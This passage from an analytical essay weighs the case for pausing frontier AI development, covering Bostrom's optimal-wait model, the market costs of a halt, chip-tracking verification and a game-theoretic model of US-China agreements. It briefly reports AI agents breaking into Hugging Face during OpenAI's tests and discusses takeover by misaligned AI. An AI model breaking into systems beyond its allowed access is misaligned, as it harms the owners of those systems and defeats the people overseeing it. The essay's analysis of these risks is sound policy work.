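Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before launch (1/40), m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the initial risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which research reduces it. Launching after t years gives a life expectancy of

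E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second counts the years after it, for those who live to see it and survive it. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Take an initial risk of 50% and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105:

1. The expression in square brackets is about 2.68, and its logarithm is 0.99.
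2. Dividing by r gives a wait of 9.4 years.
3. The risk at launch is then 50% / 2.68, or about 19%.

In the model, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting raises it to about 910 years, even though a fifth of the people die before the launch.

Changing the assumptions changes the wait. These results all start from a 50% risk:

| Risk removed each year | Other assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
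|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 50% |
| 10% | None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 90% | None | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 10% | Future years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 10% | Same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |

When research is very slow, waiting loses more life than it saves, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone. When research is very fast, only a short wait is needed. Discounting favours a longer wait because distant centuries count for less, while the prospect of a better life after launch favours a shorter one.

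The model probably overstates how many people would die during the wait. It assumes everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are far from old age. Over 9.4 years, about 7% of people would die, rather than the fifth that the model implies. With realistic death rates, the best wait would be longer.

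### Pausing late or early

Bostrom expects the pace of safety research to vary. Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, but before anyone has deployed it widely, researchers can test it directly and use its abilities in their work. The fastest gains might come in the first weeks or months, followed by about a year of good progress and then diminishing returns. Bostrom describes the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years before wide deployment, and in some it is also best to hurry to build the system.

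*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) suggests the opposite timing, with an early pause safer than a late one. Like Gan's model, it separates the danger of holding a model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to a lab's total hazard during the wait but lowers it by 0.201 afterwards. The wait adds little because the early model is fairly safe. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the total hazard, because the lab spends the year holding a much more dangerous system.

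The disagreement is mostly about whether people can safely contain such a system. If they can keep it in a laboratory and learn a lot from it, Bostrom's late pause looks attractive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests are a reason to doubt that they can. MIRI would stop well before the point where Bostrom would pause.

### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's model counts the years that living people would lose if AI killed everyone, but not the lives of people who would have been born later. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this especially strange from Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the far future.

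Bostrom states the restriction openly and leaves the wider question for later work. He also cites his 2003 result that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction. He has told critics that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of ethics, but one worth studying separately. Häggström expected this defence and calls it a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which a writer invites a bold conclusion and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Studying one part of ethics is reasonable, but a 97% threshold based only on that part is of very little use to a government deciding what to do.

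Even modest concern for future people could justify a much longer wait. In the case with a 9.4-year wait, people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait about 19.6 years instead. The risk at launch would then fall from 19% to about 6%.

Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom concedes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. One version of the model therefore gives extra years less value the more of them a person already has, which lengthens the waits somewhat. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, since old and young care about each other.

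Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, which is a serious gap in an argument that compares building superintelligence to surgery, because surgeons need the patient's permission. But a majority vote would not solve everything. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, and a healthy majority could vote to make them wait. They should be heard, but that does not entitle a company to decide for everybody.

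The assumed benefits are also open to challenge. Medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence.

An appalling distribution can also have a high average. Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42, so it would count as an improvement under the simple model.

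### What a halt would do to markets

Share price moves in September 2026 gave a small indication of what a halt could cost investors. On the Monday after Amodei first called for pacing, Nvidia fell 3%, Intel 6% and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, because companies that buy chips could profit from buying fewer.

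A real halt would put much more at risk. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has gained nearly $33 trillion since late 2022, mostly from companies tied to AI. By some estimates, AI spending accounts for about half of US economic growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026) note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest about twice as much in 2026. They think these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match.

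A crash could happen without a halt. *After the AI Crash* (2026) cites an estimate that the industry needs $2 trillion in yearly revenue to justify its investment, whereas OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $4 billion. Revenue has since grown quickly, and Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. If the boom would end in a crash anyway, a halt would only make the crash come sooner.

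Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) estimates the losses from a two-year international pause that begins in 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and progress resumes afterwards at half its unrestricted pace. The main estimates are:

| Sector | Immediate change in value | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | −69% | −64% |
| Chipmakers | −56% | −50% |
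| AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Largest cloud companies | −34% | −24% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | −12% | −1% |
| Whole S&P 500 | −28% | −18% |

The immediate loss would be about $20 trillion, depending on how much of AI's near-term value requires new training runs. The index would fall by 22% if a quarter of that value requires them, and by 31% if four fifths does. The length of the pause has a smaller effect, with a fall of 27.5% for one year and 29.6% for four.

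Most of the estimated cost of a pause is the loss of a boom that investors had expected. *Financial costs of an AI pause* projects that revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry would fall by only 2% in 2028, to $911 billion, but without a pause it would have risen to $1.52 trillion. The forecast without a pause also has economic growth reaching 30% a year by 2040, so anyone who expects less from AI should expect a smaller loss. One reader objected that the paper seems to confuse the stock market with the economy. Money that leaves AI companies can go to other businesses, though workers and lenders would still suffer during the shift.

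Existing models would remain useful throughout a pause. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that a pause in developing new models would not cause a "material slowdown" in growth. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* predicts that current capabilities could drive years of innovation if companies built enough data centres to use them. Companies could also use the chips they now use for training to serve customers, which would make AI cheaper.

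The economist Barry Eichengreen and two colleagues want to build this division into the hardware. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, they propose replacing today's AI chips with ones that can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. They argue that countries would keep the economic benefits of existing AI for a decade or more. But countries would forgo the benefits of stronger models, which could be worth far more than anything on the stock market if Bostrom is right about medicine.

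Still, market losses alone are a weak argument against preventing extinction. If we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, much less than American regulators do, losing everyone would cost $8,000 trillion. A $20 trillion loss would then be worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. But a loss that large could make a halt politically difficult. The LessWrong post *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that the difficulty grows every year as more money depends on AI.

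### The costs MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues do not present their draft treaty as free. They list five drawbacks:

- People would miss out on beneficial AI capabilities.
- Governments could abuse some of the treaty's powers for authoritarian purposes.
- The United States would give up its lead in AI.
- Inspections could leak sensitive information.
- Companies and financial markets would lose money.

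The treaty exempts existing models and specialised AI. This limits the first loss, but it would not preserve the general-purpose scientific help that Bostrom and Amodei hope for.

The second drawback of stopping is harder to limit, because a government that can monitor training runs and track researchers could use those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues recommend narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They also argue that racing ahead is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power.

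That reply is most persuasive to readers who think companies might soon succeed at alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt that they will. If they are right, a permanent dictatorship through aligned superintelligence is less likely, and the main reason to accept the treaty's risk of authoritarianism has to be preventing a takeover by misaligned AI.

### Dangers that AI might have reduced

Scott Alexander objects that a delay would prolong threats AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war. This objection is strongest if the delay is long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these threats have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year and that superintelligence would end them. A 30-year delay would add about 3 percentage points of risk, and a 100-year delay nearly 10. If either delay reduced AI risk by only 2 points, it would make humanity less safe overall.

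The best reply is that these benefits depend on solving alignment first, because an AI that escapes control would not protect anyone. Scher and colleagues add that more capable AI might help attackers before it helps defenders, even where better defences would eventually prevail. In the example, a halt that reduced AI risk by 10 points would be well worth 30 years of exposure to the other threats.

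Some of the dangers would come from the halt itself. Bostrom mentions a national-security exemption that moves AI work from civilian companies to armed forces, with less public oversight. If the halt caused a recession, people might see politics as a fight over limited resources. A pause that came too early might seem pointless, and people would then refuse to pause again when it mattered. An international ban with effective checks could prevent the military exemption, but Bostrom thinks it would be more likely to become permanent, since no country would be left to continue the work. A leading company that paused on its own would avoid many of these problems, but it could pause only until a competitor caught up.

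### Same fraction, different verdicts

The table below is based on a 50% risk of extinction, a permanent halt that removes either 90% or 60% of that risk, and an average of 40 more years of life under the halt. The value of future generations is the number of life-years per person alive today that someone would add for humanity's survival. This value is the same with or without superintelligence.

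| Life expectancy if superintelligence succeeds | Value of future generations | No halt | Halt removes 90% of the risk | Halt removes 60% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 0 | 700 | 38 | 32 |
| 60 years | 0 | 30 | 38 | 32 |
| 1,400 years | 10,000 | 5,700 | 9,538 | 8,032 |

A person who counts only living people and expects 1,400 years should reject the halt, even if it removed all the risk. A person should accept it if they expect 60 years, or if they expect 1,400 but care a great deal about future generations. Lowering the fraction from 90% to 60% doesn't change any of these conclusions.

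With a life expectancy of 1,400 years and a fraction of 90%, the two options are equal when humanity's future is worth about 1,470 life-years for each living person, or roughly 20 ordinary lifetimes. With a fraction of 60%, the figure is about 30 lifetimes. Some people would value humanity's future at zero and others in the billions, so disagreement about values matters far more than disagreement about the fraction.

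Justifying a temporary halt requires much less concern for future people. In Bostrom's model, launching immediately with a 50% risk gives living people a life expectancy of 700 years. Launching after a ten-year halt gives them more than that if the risk falls below about 37% in the meantime. If the risk is still 50%, their life expectancy drops to about 554 years, because some of them die before the launch.

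## Whether a stop can be agreed, verified and kept

Levine asks anyone who treats an attributable fraction as preventable harm to name an intervention that would quickly remove the extra risk and change nothing else. Nobody can name such an intervention for frontier AI. A treaty that halted training would also change the military balance between the United States and China and give each country a reason to cheat. To estimate what a real stop would achieve, we need a measure that allows for partial success.

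### From 90% to 9.5%

Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, point out that many people will go on smoking whatever the law says. For such cases epidemiologists have the generalised impact fraction, which is the share of a risk that would vanish if an exposure fell to some realistic level instead of zero:

generalised impact fraction = [P(D) − P(D after the intervention)] / P(D)

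Around 1950, Richard Doll calculated that 11,189 people in England and Wales had died of lung cancer and that only 1,875 would have without smoking, an attributable fraction of 83%. A campaign that prevented half of the extra deaths would have had a generalised impact fraction of 42%.

Now take the invented 20% risk of AI catastrophe, 90% of which needs frontier capability. Suppose that a halt would in practice remove only 70% of that part, and that governments have a 15% chance of adopting it. The expected reduction is

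0.90 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.0945

or about 9.5%, which lowers the risk from 20% to 18.1%.

Most of the drop from 90% to 9.5% comes from the low chance of adoption. Leaders who could adopt the halt themselves can disregard that chance, so the relevant reduction for them is 63%, which would leave a risk of 7.4%. A campaigner who raises the chance of adoption by one percentage point removes about 0.13 percentage points of risk, which is roughly a one-in-800 chance of averting a catastrophe.

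The 70% is the least reliable number, because the effect of a halt need not be proportional to the share of the industry it covers. Getting 70% of smokers to quit brings about 70% of the benefit of getting them all to quit. But if ten AI projects each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping seven lowers the total risk only from 99.9% to 87.5%, because any one of the other three could still cause one. If each project has a 5% chance, stopping seven lowers the total from 40% to 14%, which is nearly proportional. A single evader therefore matters more when each project is more dangerous, though an evader with too few chips to build anything dangerous may not matter at all.

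### Finding the chips

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of ways to verify AI agreements, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI and the supply chain for chips is easier to secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to track chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this at once, but they would have to admit foreign inspectors. The chips could instead report their own locations, but they would need better protection against tampering, since a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the location.

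Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project expects to find about 98.5% of existing chips, partly through sales records and partly because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview, estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that later monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

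The record of existing controls is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. C4ADS (2026) studied Chinese procurement records and found universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the proper credentials, so sales records would not lead an inspector to those chips.

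But smugglers were evading rules that only one of the two governments wanted. Under a joint agreement, China would have promised to declare its smuggled chips too, and any large data centre full of them would still be hard to hide. The danger is that a government would declare most of its chips and hide the rest.

The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a hidden Chinese stockpile is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, or 1.5% of the world's chips, before accounting for the chance of detection. That is more than a hundred times the 13,000 chips that could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months. But the project expects a covert programme to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, and gives it less than a 10% chance of success.

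A rough calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose a project using all the world's chips would need one year of research to reach superintelligence. If research speed were proportional to the number of chips, a project with 1.5% of them would need 67 years. If quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed, as Gan assumes, it would need about eight.

No real project has all the world's chips, though. If the leading company had 15% of them and was a year away, a hidden project with a tenth as many would need only about three years. It might need less if it could copy research that Plan A requires companies to publish. It might also never finish, because spies or whistleblowers could expose it during those years. The estimate of a decade therefore depends heavily on how research speed varies with compute, which nobody has measured well.

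### Chips that can only run models

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. MIRI notes that most chips used for inference (running a finished model) can also be used for training, so a country might claim to be serving customers while training a stronger model.

Barry Eichengreen and two colleagues proposed inference-only chips in October 2026, but replacing the chips in every large data centre with them would take years, and until then the old ones could still train models. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop retrofit kits that would limit existing chips to inference. Article VII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would similarly let inspectors restrict the connections between chips, since large training runs depend on fast communication among thousands of them. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were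 doing, the owners would have to switch those chips off.

Reinforcement learning makes inference and training harder to tell apart, because a model's practice attempts at a task are inference. A company could therefore do much of its training on chips it had declared for serving customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that developers could probably get around the looser checks. Stricter ones, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, could probably delay training by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. That delay would be useful in an emergency, but MIRI thinks safety research may need decades.

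Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that inference-only checks could support a coordinated pause but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits. This is harder, but it lets some training continue, and safety researchers need to train models as well as run them. Plan A would start with inference-only checks and add verified training later. Neither kind of check would by itself stop a permitted model from helping to invent better algorithms, which is why MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research.

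### Gan's agreement game

Imperfect monitoring may be enough if it makes cheating a bad bet. Gan models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both have paused, and either could secretly resume. The outcomes have these values to each country, in units Gan chose for illustration:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other country does not respond | 3.2 |
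| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other country advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5. Monitoring can change this:

1. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it resumes its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a probability q of being caught, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. That is no better than complying once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.
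2. The discovery has to come within a response window of w months, before the follower has caught up with the paused leader. If monitoring would expose a cheater m times a month on average, q is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w. The number 0.383, which is ln(2.2/1.5), measures the temptation to break out.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Since a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, no country will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The window must therefore last at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

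A follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it started a secret programme when the pause began. It would need longer than six months because 81% of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. The pause freezes models but not the supply of chips. Compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that started two years into the pause would have 16 times as much compute and would catch up in 5.74 months.

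| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the value in the last column falls below the 1.0 that each country would get from racing. Monitors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would think the monitoring worthwhile. Plan A's second pause is supposed to last five years.

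The date when cooperation ends depends on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable, which extends cooperation to month 25.5. A more evenly matched follower could catch up sooner. One that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could do so in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

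A 32% chance of getting caught is also low for something so dangerous. It deters a government that values the outcomes as Gan assumes, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of going undetected. The model also leaves out false alarms, which a real monitoring system would produce. Algorism makes a related objection to Plan A, that officials can explain away an alarm they would rather not believe.

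The fear of AI that may lead governments to negotiate can also make their threats less believable. The values above assume that governments see a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. If they instead believe the 80% from Gan's simulations, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. In this version, an agreement becomes possible only after 6.1 months of safety research has made a race less deadly, and it stops being worth the cost of monitoring at month 10.4.

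In this model, the window shrinks because chips accumulate, so a deal that also froze the stock of chips would prevent this. Plan A lets the stock grow, partly to keep declared projects far ahead of any hidden one, even though this enlarges the compute overhang.

### Slowing down alone

If no agreement is possible, one country might still regulate its own companies. Gan finds that this can backfire. One rule in Gan's model slows development whenever the monthly danger would exceed a ceiling. Another imposes a lag by making researchers work with an AI model from some months earlier, much as Amodei's waiting period would. Considering the leading country alone, the ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. But if a rival is racing, the ceiling raises the global probability from 80% to 97%, and the lag raises it to 87%. The generalised impact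 fraction of the ceiling is then (80 − 97)/80, or about −21%.

Both rules cause most of their delay near the end of development, when models are most dangerous. This gives the follower, which knows much less about safety, time to get close, so two countries run very dangerous projects instead of one. Spreading the delay more evenly works better. If the leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout development, the global risk falls to 41%.

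These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when one country finishes its programme. If both countries' programmes must run to completion, the rules are no longer harmful, but they barely help. The risk is 99% in a race, 99% under the ceiling and 97% under the lag.

Kokotajlo is more optimistic about acting first. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules, because Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. In Gan's model, the follower also learns mostly from the leader, but its own research speeds up as it acquires chips, so a pause by the leader slows it only for a time. If better security halved the rate at which the follower learned from the leader, the leader could pause alone for about 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead, and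 the risk after the longest such pause would be 18% instead of 29%.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

American voters might support a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The poll did not cover whether they would accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

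The Trump administration has been less enthusiastic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called Amodei's plan for pacing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. But after a summit in September, the US and China set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, without giving details, and China stated in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Neither statement commits anyone to stop training models.

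The US and Chinese governments already had some of the domestic powers that a deal would need. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, wrote in July that Washington was using export controls to decide which American models companies could release, and that Beijing was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Each was acting partly out of fear that the other would use such models to attack its networks. This fear could lead to a mutual limit or to a faster race.

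A freeze would also preserve America's lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Gan's model supports the first point. If the leader can expect 60% of the control over AI instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement is worth keeping only until month 2.9. Plan A tries to avoid this by letting other countries catch up. According to Astral Codex Ten, China might welcome an enforced tie because it is currently losing. But letting other countries catch up makes the deal harder to sell in Washington.

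Researchers are preparing in case the politics change. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both Chinese and Western authors, examines how far the two countries could cooperate on verification. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to use the new dialogue to prepare verification measures. This work could matter even with no treaty in sight, because equipment that takes two years to develop would come too late if work on it began during a six-month crisis.

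Plan A's creators put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. In the earlier example, this range would give an expected reduction of 3–13%.

### What earlier treaties suggest

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides accepted some inspections on each other's territory. According to *Proving the Negative* in War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspections.

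A similar compromise on AI might cover the giant data centres that satellites can see and leave out small clusters and research. War on the Rocks adds that each gain in assurance can expose valuable secrets, and that better AI tools for analysing inspection data would make this worse, because they would reveal more about innocent activity as well as cheating. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, think arms control is rare largely because a country must show enough to prove it is complying but not so much that it becomes vulnerable.

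Rival countries have made agreements and kept them for a while. The START treaties lasted about three decades, until Russia suspended its participation in the last of them in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. That treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years before the United States withdrew. An AI agreement as durable as START might last until the research it was meant to protect was finished, but one as short-lived as the Iran deal would end soon after inspections began.

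The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful of these precedents, and nearly every country joined it. The economist Scott Barrett, also cited by Gan, argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make it in each country's interest to join and comply. The protocol did this partly by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. An AI agreement could similarly deny outsiders chips, since so few companies make them. But manufacturers found substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI has nothing equally powerful to replace it. A single hidden AI project might also be enough for a catastrophe, while a few leftover factories making the chemicals could not undo the protocol's benefits.

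Kokotajlo thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that favours agreement. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to go off by accident, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home. Advanced AI might turn on the country that built it or help its leader seize power, so each side has reasons to want limits on its own AI development.

Kokotajlo's preferred precedent is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries had been close to enemies and never fully trusted each other, and the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout. Yet their officials were in constant contact about supplies and strategy, and Kokotajlo expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to work together in the same way under Plan A. However, the wartime allies had a visible common enemy, and they were in an arms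 race within a few years of defeating it.
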